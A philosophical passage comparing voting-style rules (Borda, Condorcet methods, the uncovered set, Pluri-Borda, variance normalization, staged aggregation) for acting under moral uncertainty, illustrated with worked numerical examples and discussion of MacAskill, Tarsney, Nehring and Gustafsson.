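The simplest rule is to follow the value system with the most weight. Gustafsson notes that Ted Lockhart gave this rule its disparaging name, My Favourite Theory. A similar rule, My Favourite Option, is to choose the option most likely to be best. To apply it, we add up the weight of the value systems that rank each option first, as in plurality voting.

These two rules pick different options for Jane. T1 is the value system with the most weight, so My Favourite Theory picks A. But T2 and T3 both rank D first and together have 6/16 of the weight, so My Favourite Option picks D.

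My Favourite Theory is immune to splitting options but not to splitting value systems. Suppose Jane distinguishes two versions of utilitarianism that rank her options identically, and gives them weights of 3/16 and 2/16. T4 now has the most weight of any view, so under this rule she should bomb the factory instead of the hospital. The Borda rule doesn't have this problem, and neither does My Favourite Option, which adds up the weight of all the views that share a favourite.

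My Favourite Option also needs very little information. Tarsney suggests that every moral theory must at least sort options into permissible and impermissible ones. My Favourite Option needs only this sorting, though many theories add further structure. Tarsney points out that if the theories provide nothing more, the Borda rule is equivalent to My Favourite Option. Suppose there are n options and a theory permits k of them. Each permitted option scores n − k and each forbidden one scores −k, so a permitted option is n points ahead of a forbidden one, whatever k is. The winner is therefore the option permitted by theories with the most total weight.

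The rules can give different results when rankings have more than two levels. Both favourite-based rules then ignore the lower places, as they did in Julia's case.

### Winning head to head

A Condorcet method picks the option that beats every other one head to head, if there is one. MacAskill and colleagues call these methods the "gold standard" of voting theory. The methods differ in what they do when no option beats all the others. The prototype is the Simpson–Kramer method, which picks the option whose worst defeat is smallest.

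The table gives the margins in Jane's case before and after she raises T5's weight.

| Contest | Before (sixteenths) | After (twentieths) |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | A by 6 | A by 2 |
| A against C | A by 6 | A by 2 |
| A against D | D by 6 | D by 10 |
| B against C | B by 8 | B by 4 |
| B against D | B by 2 | D by 2 |
| C against D | C by 4 | C by 8 |

Before the change, the worst defeats are 6 for A, 6 for B, 8 for C and 4 for D, so D wins. Afterwards they are 10, 2, 4 and 8, so B wins. Becoming more confident in T5 has therefore led Jane to switch from D to B, even though T5 ranks D above B.

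This happens because T5's other pairwise rankings also gain weight. T5 ranks C above D, which makes D's worst defeat larger, and it ranks B above A, which makes B's worst defeat smaller. These effects outweigh its ranking of D above B. The Schulze method and Ranked Pairs, which are more sophisticated Condorcet methods, also switch from D to B.

Under the Borda rule, with one point for every option ranked below, the totals are as follows.

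| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | **27** | 26 | 19 | 24 |
| After | 27 | 30 | 31 | **32** |

The verdict moves from A, which T5 ranks last, to D, which it ranks second. (A footnote in the book gives lower totals for B, C and D after the change, because it counts T5's weight as 4 instead of 5. That puts B ahead of C, but D still wins.)

### Updating Consistency

MacAskill and colleagues call the relevant principle Updating Consistency. Suppose a value system ranks x above y, and x is also above y in the overall result. If that system's weight rises and the other systems' weights all fall in proportion, x must stay above y.

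The Borda rule always meets this condition. Raising one value system's weight has the same effect as adding more voters with its ranking and then rescaling. The new voters all give x more points than y, so they increase x's lead, and rescaling can't reverse it. The argument works for any scoring rule, including My Favourite Option. My Favourite Theory also meets the condition. If the value system that gains weight becomes the heaviest, its ranking becomes the result, and otherwise the result doesn't change.

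So Updating Consistency counts against Condorcet methods, but it doesn't favour the Borda rule over every rival. To get to the Borda rule, MacAskill and colleagues add two more conditions. The first is that a higher place must always earn more points than a lower one, which excludes My Favourite Option. The second, the disputed Cancellation condition, gives every pair of adjacent places the same gap in points.

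Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that the problem affects Condorcet methods in general. Voting theorists call it the no-show paradox, because a voter can get a better result by staying at home. The proof needs at least four options. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice* (2024) notes that with three, Condorcet's own proposal agrees with many modern methods, including Simpson–Kramer. Simpson–Kramer meets Updating Consistency in the three-option case. Suppose x is ahead of y, and the value system gaining weight ranks x above y. Then x stays ahead. If that value system ranks x first, x's worst defeat shrinks by the full amount of the added weight, and y's can't shrink by more. If it ranks the third option first, both of y's margins worsen by the full amount, and x's worst defeat can't grow by more.

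A Condorcet method can also avoid the paradox when there are few voters. *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* (2016) used a computer search to find one that does so for up to 11 voters, though it could describe the method only as a lookup table. That doesn't help someone who is morally uncertain, since she can divide her credence as finely as she likes.

One could settle for a weaker condition called positive involvement, which requires that a winning option still win when a value system that ranks it first gains weight. The Simpson–Kramer method meets this condition for any number of options, by the first half of the argument above. But the condition doesn't protect T5 in Jane's case, because T5 ranks D only second.

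Holliday (2024) proved that a Condorcet method with even the weaker condition, positive involvement, can't also have all three of these properties: never choosing an option that loses every contest, leaving only ties that are easy to break, and depending only on the relative sizes of the margins. The Simpson–Kramer method lacks the first. In an example from Nehring, three options beat each other in a cycle by a third of the weight, and a fourth loses to each of them by a tiny margin. The fourth wins because its worst defeat is the smallest.

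MacAskill and colleagues object to violations of Updating Consistency because they think it would be perverse for growing confidence in a view to lower the ranking of an option that the view favours. A defender of Condorcet methods could answer that Jane has gained confidence in everything T5 implies, including that C is better than D, and that this may be relevant to how good a choice D is. Someone who uses the Borda rule can't dismiss this answer outright, because under that rule a third option can change the order of two others.

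The violation is harder to excuse when parties share a fund. Under the Simpson–Kramer method, a party with T5's ranking would get its second choice with a stake of one sixteenth but only its third choice with a stake of a quarter, so it would do better to give most of its stake away.

### The uncovered set

Christian Tarsney has proposed a Condorcet method that often permits several options. Option A covers option B if A beats B, A beats everything that B beats, and A loses only to options that also beat B. A morally uncertain person may choose any option in the uncovered set, which contains every option that no other option covers. The rule uses only the winner of each contest, so a win by 51 to 49 counts the same as one by 99 to 1.

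Before Jane raises T5's weight, B covers C, because B beats C and also beats D, the only option that C beats. No other option is covered, so she may choose A, B or D. Afterwards A covers B, and she may choose A, C or D, so C, which T5 ranks first, has replaced B, which T5 ranks third.

Tarsney thinks the uncovered set mostly avoids the argument from Updating Consistency. It can't produce the kind of reversal that troubled Jane. If we ignore ties, an option is alone in the uncovered set only if it beats every other option. Suppose x is the only permitted choice, and a value system that ranks x above y gains weight. Then x still beats y, so y can't become the only permitted choice.

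Milder violations remain possible. Suppose 55 per cent of the weight is on the ranking A, B, C, 25 per cent on B, C, A and 20 per cent on C, A, B. A beats B by 75 to 25 and C by 55 to 45, so only A is permitted. If the weight of C, A, B rises from 20 per cent to a third, C beats A, while A still beats B and B still beats C. All three options are now permitted, including B, the worst option on the view that gained weight, but also C, the best option on that view.

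A more serious difficulty is that Jane can carry out only one option, so she still has to choose from the uncovered set. If she uses a fixed rule that always selects one uncovered option, the procedure is a single-winner Condorcet method, and Moulin's result applies again. She can avoid that result by choosing arbitrarily, but then the uncovered set gives her less guidance than the Borda rule does. If there are no ties and no option beats all the others, the uncovered set contains at least three options.

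In return, she gets more stability when the list of options changes. In the earlier case where adding z replaced x with y as the Borda winner, x still beats everything by 60 to 40, however many such options we add. More generally, a dominated option never enters the uncovered set, and adding one never removes anything from it.

Adding a dominated option can, however, make another option permitted. Suppose three equally weighted value systems rank four options in the orders w, v, d, x; d, x, w, v; and x, v, d, w. Then x covers w. If we add z, the rankings might become w, v, d, z, x; d, z, x, w, v; and x, v, d, w, z. All three place z below d, so d dominates z. But w beats z and z beats x, so x no longer covers w, and w becomes permitted.

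The rule also satisfies expansion consistency, which requires that an option x chosen from each of two lists also be chosen from the combined list. *Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting* (2022) names the uncovered set among the methods that meet this condition. The rule meets it because any option that covered x in the combined list would come from one of the original lists and would already have covered x there.

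### Nehring's middle way

Nehring tries to keep using the information in the margins while making the result depend less on which other options are on the list. He starts from a test he calls ordinal dominance. One option dominates another if it has a better margin against every option, with an option's margin against itself counted as zero. For example, Julia's retrial dominates the guilty verdict. The test rules out My Favourite Option without assigning points to places, and Nehring proves that the Borda rule is the only scoring rule that always passes it.

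Many other rules pass, including some of the generalised Borda rules described earlier, which weight each margin by the importance of the opposing option. He suggests giving each option the total weight of the value systems that rank it first, and calls the result the Pluri-Borda rule. Equivalently, suppose we draw two value systems at random, with probabilities proportional to their weights. The winner is the option that the first system is most likely to rank above the second system's favourite, with a tie counting as half.

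In Jane's case, the first-place weights before the change are 5 for A, 4 for B, 1 for C and 6 for D. D beats A by 6, loses to B by 2 and loses to C by 4. Multiplying each margin by the opponent's weight gives D a total of (6 × 5) − (2 × 4) − (4 × 1) = 18. A gets −6, B −10 and C −38, so D wins. After the change, A gets −42, B −2, C 22 and D 18, so C, T5's favourite, wins.

Dominated options get no weight because they are nobody's favourite, and exact clones share the weight of the original. The rule therefore avoids the Borda rule's worst problems with which options are listed, and it usually picks a single winner.

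The Pluri-Borda rule has a strange fault, which Nehring acknowledges: an option can lose because a value system ranks it higher. Suppose 51 per cent of the weight is on the ranking A, B, C, 24 per cent on B, C, A and 25 per cent on C, B, A. The rule picks B, although A beats both rivals by 51 to 49, because B does much better than A against C. If we then discover that the third value system really ranks B above C, B loses. C is no longer anyone's favourite, so its weight falls to zero, and A beats B in the only comparison that still counts.

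Nehring replies that moving an option up should help it only if everything else stays the same, and here the relevance of C has changed. MacAskill and colleagues would probably not accept this. They set aside instant-runoff voting, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes, because moving an option up can make it lose, a flaw they call devastating.

Ranking all the options by their Pluri-Borda totals can also violate Updating Consistency. Suppose there are 20 votes for A, C, B; 7 for C, A, B; 10 for B, C, A; 63 for C, B, A; and one for A, B, C. C wins, and A finishes just ahead of B. Adding four more votes for A, B, C puts B ahead of A, even though those votes rank A first.

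Nehring also considers a more cautious rule, the Essential Set, introduced by Bhaskar Dutta and Jean-François Laslier. It contains every option with a positive probability in some maximal lottery. A maximal lottery assigns probabilities to the options so that its average margin against every option is at least zero. For Jane, the maximal lottery's probabilities are 1/7 for A, 3/7 for B and 3/7 for D before the change, and 4/7 for B, 1/7 for C and 2/7 for D afterwards. By T5's standards the new lottery is better, because the chance of the worst option falls from 1/7 to zero, the chance of the best rises from zero to 1/7, and the chance of one of the top two stays at 3/7.

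Removing options outside the Essential Set never changes it, so it satisfies Contraction Consistency, which the Borda rule violated when a job applicant withdrew. In the applicant example, the Essential Set contains all three applicants. Like the uncovered set, it leaves at least three options whenever no option beats all the others, ties aside, and it can violate Updating Consistency by adding extra options.

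### Incomplete rankings

All these rules assume that each value system can compare any two options. But some moral views may hold that neither of two options is better and that they are not equally good either. Someone might think this about a career in music and a career in medicine.

The full Borda score treats incomparable options like tied ones, since neither gains or loses a point from the other. This can go badly wrong. Suppose a value system with a weight of 70 ranks A above a slightly worse version of it, A−, but treats both as incomparable with B. A second system, with a weight of 30, ranks the options B, A, A−. A gets 70 points from the first system, all for being better than A−, and none from the second. B gets none from the first and 2 × 30 = 60 from the second. So A wins, although the only system that compares A with B ranks B higher.

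The philosopher Lee Elkin argues that extending the Borda rule to incomplete rankings fails, and proposes approval voting instead. Each value system can approve any number of options, and the option whose approving systems have the most total weight wins. One way to apply this is to count a value system as approving every option that it doesn't rank below another available one. In the example, the first system then approves A and B and the second approves only B, so B wins by 100 to 70.

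This version is simple and doesn't need a complete ranking. But when the rankings are complete, only each value system's favourites count as approved, so approval voting becomes My Favourite Option and likewise ignores lower places. If we also count options further down as approved, Julia's retrial can win, but then we need to know which options are acceptable under each value system. A theory that permits several options supplies that information, but it isn't part of the ranking, so approval voting that relies on it is no longer a ranking-only method.

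### When parties can misreport

Condorcet methods have a reputation for being hard to manipulate. This matters when parties sharing a fund could lie about their rankings, but not when someone is weighing moral theories.

Suppose three parties have to choose one of three programmes.

| Party's stake | True ranking |
|---|---|
| 40 | y, x, z |
| 35 | x, y, z |
| 25 | z, x, y |

With honest rankings, the Borda totals are 135 for x, 115 for y and 50 for z. But if the party with a stake of 40 falsely submits the ranking y, z, x, the totals become 95 for x, 115 for y and 90 for z, and its favourite, y, wins. The party keeps y first and only lowers y's main rival, a tactic known as burying.

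If several parties do this, they can all end up worse off. Suppose one party with a stake of 55 ranks four programmes x, y, z, v, and another with a stake of 45 ranks them y, x, z, v. Honest rankings give x 255 points and y 245. If each party moves the other's favourite to the bottom, the reported rankings are x, z, v, y and y, z, v, x. Now z wins with 200 points, against 165 for x, 135 for y and 100 for v, although both parties prefer x and y to z.

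A Condorcet method would have prevented this, since the party with 55 per cent can make x win every contest. But under such a method, a party with more than half the stakes always gets its way, whatever the others prefer. The Borda rule gives smaller parties more influence, whether or not they report their rankings honestly.

Condorcet methods can also be manipulated when no party has a majority. In the three-party example, x beats y by 60 to 40 and z by 75 to 25 under honest rankings. If the largest party buries x, then z beats x by 65 to 35. The largest margin of defeat is then 30 for x, 20 for y and 50 for z, so y wins under the Simpson–Kramer method as well. The uncovered set grows from x alone to all three programmes, which gives the party a chance of y but also a risk of z.

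No ranking-only rule that always picks a single winner fully solves the problem. Endriss explains in *Vote Manipulation in the Presence of Multiple Sincere Ballots* that, by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, every non-dictatorial voting rule with three or more candidates sometimes gives voters a reason to misreport their preferences. My Favourite Theory avoids this only because it makes the party with the largest stake a dictator. Drawing a party at random and adopting its favourite also removes the incentive, but leaves the result to chance.

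The theorem assumes that each ranking has only one honest ballot, so it doesn't directly apply to approval voting. A party that ranks the programmes y, x, z can honestly approve of y alone or of both y and x. It doesn't need to lie, but it can still choose between these ballots tactically.

The table compares the rules.

| Rule | Information used | Jane's choice, before → after | Always picks an option that beats all others? | Updating Consistency? | Can adding a dominated option change the result? |
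|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | The heaviest system's ranking | A → A or C | No | Yes | No |
| My Favourite Option | Weight of first places | D → D | No | Yes | No |
| Approval voting (best options only) | Which options each system ranks below no other | D → D | No | Yes | No |
| Simpson–Kramer | Each option's worst defeat | D → B | Yes | Only with three options or fewer | No |
| Uncovered set | Winner of each contest | A, B or D → A, C or D | Yes | No, but no outright reversals | Yes, by letting in another option |
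| Essential Set | All the margins | A, B or D → B, C or D | Yes | No, but no outright reversals | No |
| Pluri-Borda | Margins and first places | D → C | No | Not for the full ranking | No |
| Borda | Sum of the margins | A → D | No | Yes | Yes |

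## What if some value systems give only a ranking and others give magnitudes?

All the rules compared so far need the same kind of input from every value system. But someone might divide her credence between a Kantian view that only ranks her options and two forms of utilitarianism that also imply how much better one option is than another. She can't average the three views without numbers that the Kantian view lacks, and if she uses only rankings, she ignores the magnitudes that the utilitarian views provide.

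Tarsney calls this the problem of structural diversity and describes three responses. Structural enrichment adds numbers to the views that lack them, for example by turning rankings into Borda scores. Structural depletion uses only the structure that all the views share. Multi-stage aggregation first combines views of the same kind, using whatever rule suits them, and then combines the results.

A mixture of rankings and magnitudes is only the simplest case. An extreme libertarian view might only sort acts into permissible and impermissible. Other views might give some things infinite value, or give each option two scores and use the second only to break ties in the first. Tarsney suspects that common-sense morality is itself mixed, allowing precise comparisons when the same good goes to different numbers of people but only rough ones when beauty is at stake.

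### Why two options aren't enough

Suppose some value systems give only a ranking and others give magnitudes. If a rule settles each pair of options using only the value systems' ratings of those two, the same value system always wins.

Suppose one view only ranks options, another gives interval-scale scores, and they have no common unit. The first ranks x above y, and the second scores y above x. Only the order of the first view's numbers matters, so we can stretch them however we like, and we can also change the second view's zero and unit. By rescaling, we can turn any such conflict into any other, so the rule for combining the views must settle them all the same way. They can't all be ties, because then we could make x slightly better on both views and it would still tie with y, although the improved x must rank above the original. So the same view prevails in every conflict.

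Weymark and Khmelnitskaya (2000), in *Social choice with independent subgroup utility scales*, proved a more general result for groups whose members may be comparable with each other but not with outsiders. If the overall ranking is continuous and puts x above y whenever everyone prefers x, it depends on only one group.

In *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, Hedden and Nebel (2024) argue that the weak point is the assumption that rescaling can never matter. The number for an object's length may double because the object is twice as long or because someone has switched from inches to half-inches. A rule should ignore the change of unit but needn't ignore the change in length. Dropping the assumption makes many rules possible, though Hedden and Nebel don't recommend one. Methods based on the Borda rule avoid the problem differently, by letting the other options affect how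 x and y compare.

### Ignoring the magnitudes

Depletion adds no information to the views, and it works for any mixture of views that share some structure. Tarsney's main objection is that it discards information even when that information is easy to use.

In his example, Alice has 49 per cent credence in a hedonistic consequentialism that values only pleasure, 49 per cent in a pluralistic version that also values beauty, and 2 per cent in a non-consequentialist view that only ranks her options. The first two agree about the value of pleasure, so she can use a unit of pleasure to compare them. Hedonism favours Y over X by 1 unit, pluralism favours X over Y by 100 units, and the third view ranks Y above X. If only the order counts, Y wins with 51 per cent of her credence to X's 49 per cent.

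Without the third view, Alice would average the other two and choose X. Her 2 per cent credence in a view without magnitudes therefore makes her ignore the magnitudes of the two views that share the other 98 per cent. Even a credence of one in a million would have this effect if including any ordinal view meant reducing the others to rankings.

Depletion also treats moral doubts differently from factual ones. Nobody thinks it's fine to drink a cup of coffee that has a 49 per cent chance of containing a deadly poison, even though it's more likely to be safe, because people take account of how bad the poison would be. A supporter of depletion has to use magnitudes for factual doubts like this one but discard them for moral doubts.

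### Combining views in stages

Tarsney illustrates staging with a driver, Carl, whose truck is heading for five trapped people because someone has sabotaged his brakes. Betty can save them only by destroying the truck, which would kill Carl and destroy a dozen priceless artworks and the only score of a newly rediscovered Beethoven symphony. She again has credence in hedonism and pluralism, and also in two deontological views that disagree about killing an innocent person who threatens others.

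| Value system | Weight | Destroy the truck | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | 30 | −30 | −100 |
| Pluralism | 30 | −230 | −100 |
| First deontological view | 25 | permissible | impermissible |
| Second deontological view | 15 | impermissible | permissible |

If each view's weight goes to the option it ranks first, destroying the truck wins by 55 to 45. If Betty first averages the two consequentialist views, destroying the truck scores −130 and doing nothing scores −100. Their combined weight of 60 then goes to doing nothing, which wins by 75 to 25.

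Staging uses the available magnitudes without inventing any for views that give only a ranking. But its result can depend on which views are combined first, and a long sequence of stages would be too complicated to be a plausible requirement of rationality. Tarsney therefore proposes only two stages. The first combines views that call for the same rule, and the second combines everything using a rule that needs only the structure common to all views.

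MacAskill and colleagues consider a three-stage version that first averages each set of comparable views, then combines the results with any incomparable interval-scale views by variance normalization, and finally brings in the ordinal views with the Borda rule. MacAskill defended something very similar in a 2010 thesis, but he and his colleagues reject the three-stage version in their book because of the following case, in which the second and third views are comparable.

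| Value system | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First view (ranking only) | 4/9 | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Second view | 2/9 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Third view | 3/9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

The second view has two fifths of the pair's combined weight and the third has three fifths, so their weighted averages are 8 for A, 10 for B and 12 for C. This gives the ranking C, B, A, with a weight of 5/9. If we combine it with the first view by the Borda rule, which gives each option a point for every option ranked below it, C wins with 10/9, followed by B with 1 and A with 8/9.

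Suppose the person now rejects the second view completely. The other two views keep their relative proportions, so the first has 4/7 of the weight and the third has 3/7. A gets 8/7, B gets 1 and C gets 6/7, so A wins. The second view ranked A first, yet A wins only after that view has lost all its weight. This violates Updating Consistency, the principle the book also used against Condorcet methods.

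The reversal happens because staging changes what a step in the first view's ranking is worth. Suppose each step is worth s units on the scale that the other two views share. With the original weights, A beats C if s is more than 2.5. Staging in effect sets s equal to the gap between neighbouring averages, which is only 2 because the second and third views largely cancel out. Without the second view, A beats C if s is more than 7.5, and the gap is 10. Removing the second view therefore makes each step worth five times as much, although the first view has not changed.

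### Giving every view the same variance

MacAskill and colleagues prefer to combine all the views in one step. They give each ordinal view's options their full Borda scores, rescale all the views so that their scores have the same variance, and then take a single weighted average. They rescale comparable views together to preserve their common unit.

In the example, the first view's Borda scores are 2, 0 and −2, with a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 1.63. The second and third views' scores, taken together, have a standard deviation of 8.16. After rescaling, a step is the same size on all three views, so we can write the scores as 1, 0 and −1. A then gets 4/9 + 2/9 − 3/9 = 1/3, B gets 0 and C gets −1/3, so A wins. A still wins without the second view, with 1/7 against −1/7 for C.

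MacAskill and colleagues see the method as further support for scoring rules over Condorcet methods. Condorcet methods don't give the ordinal views scores that can be averaged, so the value systems would have to be combined in stages.

We should rescale before averaging. If we average the second and third views first and then rescale the result, we stretch 8, 10, 12 until its small gaps are as large as the first view's steps, and C wins by 5/9 to 4/9. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, which covers training artificial agents to act on several moral theories, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) suggest averaging first. They would merge comparable theories into one "virtual" theory and then handle the remaining incomparable ones, for which one of their two methods is variance normalization. In a single choice like this one, merging and then normalizing by variance would reproduce the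 reversal.

### Indifference among bad options

All rankings of the same options have the same variance if they contain no ties, so rescaling them to equalize their variance makes no difference. Rescaling can make a large difference when some rankings contain ties, as in Tarsney's million-option case, described earlier. There, ten ordinal views agree on the best 100 options, and only the tenth is indifferent between all the rest.

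On each of the other nine views, the full Borda scores run from 999,999 down to −999,999 in steps of 2, with a standard deviation of about 577,350. On the tenth view, the good options' scores also go down in steps of 2, from 999,999 to 999,801, but every bad option scores −100. Because almost all the tenth view's scores are the same, their standard deviation is only about 9,999.5. To equalise the variances, we have to make its steps about 57.7 times as large as the others'.

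With these scores, 1 per cent of the weight doesn't guarantee that the tenth view's favourite wins, although Tarsney writes in the penultimate draft of his article that it does. At that weight, a step on the tenth view counts for 0.01 × 57.7, or 0.58, while a step on which the other nine agree counts for 0.99. The table shows how much weight the tenth view needs.

| What the tenth view needs to do | Without rescaling | With equal variances |
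|---|---|---|
| Overrule nine views that rank the good options in exactly the opposite order | over 50% | over 1.7% |
| Make its favourite win whatever the other rankings are | over 99% | over 63% |

The distortion is still very large. Suppose the nine views have 11 per cent of the weight each and their rankings of the good options are unrelated. Their scores for these options will mostly cancel out, so the combined scores will typically vary only a third as much as a single view's would at full weight. The equivalent figure for the tenth view is 0.58, so with 1 per cent of the weight it has more influence over the choice than the other nine put together.

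The size of the effect depends on how much of the list the bad options take up. If they make up a fraction b of a long list, the tenth view's steps grow by a factor of

1 / √(1 − b³)

This is about 1.07 when b is a half, 1.9 when b is nine tenths, and 57.7 in Tarsney's case. An option measure that gave all the bad options together only half the total size would almost remove the problem, if there were a principled way to choose such a measure.

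Equal variances also undermine the best argument for Borda's equal steps, which is that an option that loses every head-to-head contest can't win. Suppose three options have these rankings:

| Ranking | Weight |
|---|---|
| x, then y and z tied | 48 |
| y, z, x | 26 |
| z, y, x | 26 |

x loses to both y and z by 52 to 48. The ordinary full Borda totals are −8 for x and 4 each for y and z. But the first ranking's scores of 2, −1 and −1 have a smaller variance than the other rankings' scores of 2, 0 and −2. Once we divide each set by its standard deviation, x gets 4.2 and the other two get −2.1 each, so x wins.

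With more options, x can win despite much heavier defeats. Suppose there are 47 options, one view ranks x first and all the others equal, and the remaining views rank x last but are otherwise evenly balanced. Then x wins if the first view has just over a fifth of the weight, even though x loses every contest by almost four to one.

One simple fix is to divide every ordinal view's scores by the same number, such as the standard deviation of a ranking without ties. The tenth view would then get no extra influence, and the margins would add up as before. But MacAskill and colleagues argue for equal variances because they think equal variance best captures what it means to give each view an equal say, and they explicitly extend this argument to rankings with ties. Adopting the fix means giving up that argument for ordinal views.

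Variance normalization has a similar problem when the views all give magnitudes. Tarsney imagines ten options, one of which is terrible on every view. On half the views, it is about ten times as far below the best option as the second-worst is, and on the other half, it is about ten billion times as far. The second half then has almost no influence on the choice among the nine reasonable options, because the two halves disagree about how bad the tenth is, even though nobody would choose it.

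### Is the objection to staging fatal?

MacAskill and colleagues write that the objection to staging "looks fatal". Tarsney replies that their own method has the same fault. In the following case, the first two views are comparable with each other but not with the third.

| Value system | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First view | 3/10 | 1 | 0 | −1,000,000,000 |
| Second view | 4/10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
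| Third view | 3/10 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The first two views have to be rescaled together. C's enormous negative score then shrinks their preference for A over B almost to nothing, so the third view determines the result and B wins. If the person then rejects the first view, A wins by 4/7 to 3/7, so rejecting a view that ranked A first has again made A win. The same thing happens if the third view gives only the ranking B, A, C.

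A less extreme score would give the same result. If the first view gave C a score of −3, B would still win at first and A afterwards. So ordinary disagreements can produce reversals under the one-step method too.

A second example involves factual uncertainty. Suppose a single moral view scores A, B and C as 20, 10 and 0 if the world is one way and as 0, 10 and 20 if it is another. If we calculate the view's expected scores before comparing it with other views, we are already using two stages, so the earlier reversal can occur again. MacAskill and colleagues respond by averaging over moral and factual possibilities together. This overrides any moral view that has its own approach to risk, such as one that recommends the option with the best worst case. They accept this because they regard the treatment of uncertainty as a matter of rationality, not morality.

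Updating Consistency therefore gives little reason to prefer one method to the other. MacAskill and colleagues endorse the one-step method "very tentatively", while Tarsney tentatively defends staging as the least bad of the three responses. Staging works better when only a few comparable views differ greatly in their stakes, as in Alice's case, because it doesn't have to turn rankings into magnitudes. Its main weakness is that when comparable views are closely divided, their full combined weight goes to the narrow winner, much as an American state may give all its electoral votes to a candidate who barely won there.

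*The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* instead suggests representing a view by every set of numbers that fits it. If a view only ranks options, the steps between them then have no definite size. In the case with weights of 4/9, 2/9 and 3/9, A is best if each step in the first view is worth more than 2.5 units on the shared scale, and C is best if each is worth less. B is best if the step from B to A is worth less than 2.5 units and the step from C to B is worth more.

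If the first view gives only a ranking, it rules out none of these possibilities, so all three options are permissible. The paper accepts that its approach would usually prohibit only options that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. But someone with a rough idea of the sizes of the steps might be able to rule out more options. A Kantian who is sure that every step matters at least half as much as a 10-unit step on the other views can choose A without giving the steps exact values.

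When parties share a fund, both methods give them new ways to gain by misreporting. Under staging, the party with a stake of 2/9 could hide its magnitudes and submit only the ranking A, B, C. Its preferences would no longer be averaged with the third party's, and its favourite, A, would win by 6/9 to 3/9. Under equal variances, a party could claim to be indifferent between all the options that nobody wants. In the million-option case, this would make its preferences between the good options count almost 58 times as much.

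## Can ranking-only decisions miss trades that every value system would accept?

The cases so far involve one decision at a time, but people face many. If two value systems disagree about which decisions matter most, both may do better when each gives way on the decisions it treats as minor. A person who uses rankings to settle each decision separately can miss such trades.

Gustafsson (2022) argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that the Borda rule and other rules that avoid comparing value across theories can prescribe a series of choices that every theory a person takes seriously rates as worse, in expectation, than the opposite series. He and Torpman had earlier defended one of these rules, My Favourite Theory, partly because it leads to consistent choices over time (*In defence of my favourite theory*, 2014).

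### Two theories and a new argument

In Gustafsson's main case, a person gives equal credence to two moral theories, T1 and T2. She knows that a new paper makes a strong case for one of them, but not which one. Reading it will raise her credence in the theory it supports to, say, 60 per cent. She will then have to choose between the best option according to that theory and a compromise. Each column of the table uses its own theory's scale.

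| The paper supports | Option | Value on T1 | Value on T2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | T1's favourite | 5 | 1 |
| T1 | Compromise | 4 | 4 |
| T2 | T2's favourite | 1 | 5 |
| T2 | Compromise | 4 | 4 |

If the paper supports T1, the full Borda score of T1's favourite is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and the compromise gets −0.2. If it supports T2, T2's favourite wins in the same way. Someone who follows the Borda rule therefore never compromises.

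To see how good this policy is if T1 is true, we need the probability that the paper supports T1, given that T1 is true. Before she reads it, the probability that T1 is true and the paper supports it is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Dividing by the probability that T1 is true, which is 0.5, gives 0.6. The policy's expected value on T1 is therefore

0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4

Always compromising would be worth 4. The figures for T2 are the same, so she knows before opening the paper that, whichever theory is true, her policy has a lower expected value than always compromising. If the paper moves her credence by ε instead of 0.1, never compromising is worth 3 + 4ε on each theory, which is less than 4 whenever ε is below 1/4.

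Each of these calculations uses only one theory's numbers, so a defender of the Borda rule can't reply that the complaint depends on a common unit across theories, as they can for some of the losses in single decisions.

It may seem odd that the paper also determines which options she faces. In Gustafsson's second case, chance settles the options instead, as if by a coin toss. On heads, she can take an option worth 7 on T1 and 1 on T2. On tails, she can take one worth 1 on T1 and 7 on T2. Either way, she can choose a compromise worth 6 on both. If she follows the Borda rule, she turns down the compromise only when the coin and the paper favour the same theory. With the same change in credence as before, following the rule has an expected value of 0.3 × 7 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 6 = 5.3 on each theory, compared with 6 for always compromising.

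Switching to another ranking-only rule doesn't help, because with two theories and two options, every rule in the earlier comparison table picks the top-ranked option of the theory with more weight. Drawing lots between the theories in proportion to her credences would do slightly better in the main case, but would still be worth only 3.64 on each theory.

### Can the Borda rule avoid the loss?

Gustafsson assumes that both theories have interval scales, whereas MacAskill and colleagues reserve the Borda rule for theories that only rank options. Such a theory needn't imply that the compromise is better than a 60 per cent chance of its favourite and a 40 per cent chance of its least favourite. But this only partly limits the objection, because a theory could rank the compromise above that gamble without specifying exactly how much better one option is than another. And variance normalization,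 MacAskill and colleagues' rule for interval-scale theories with no common unit, always agrees with the Borda rule when there are two theories and two options.

Another solution is to choose a plan before reading the paper and stick to it. Each of the four plans earns a point for every plan ranked below it.

| Plan | Expected value on T1 | Expected value on T2 | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise only if the paper supports T2 | 4.6 | 2.8 | 3 |
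| Always compromise | 4 | 4 | **4** |
| Never compromise | 3.4 | 3.4 | 2 |
| Compromise only if the paper supports T1 | 2.8 | 4.6 | 3 |

The Borda rule now recommends always compromising. Gustafsson objects that sticking to the plan means ignoring new moral evidence, and that nothing makes the moment before she read the paper special. He thinks what she should do now can't depend on options she no longer has. Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, similarly holds that "the dead hand of her past credences" shouldn't govern her.

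The charge of ignoring evidence is a little unfair, since each plan includes a response to either result. But the plans' scores rely on credences she no longer has, and it isn't clear why she should defer to them. Parties who share a fund have a better reason to keep to a plan, because they can sign a contract. Suppose two parties are about to toss a coin for control of the fund, and the winner can either take 5 and leave the other 1, or give both 4. Before the toss, never compromising is worth an expected 3 to each party and compromising is worth 4, so both would agree to bind the winner to the compromise.

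Broad scoring, which counts all conceivable options, would also change the result in some cases, but it needs a measure over those options. For variance normalization, MacAskill and colleagues suggest basing the measure on a person's credences before she had any evidence. Gustafsson finds it implausible that what she should do now depends on those initial credences.

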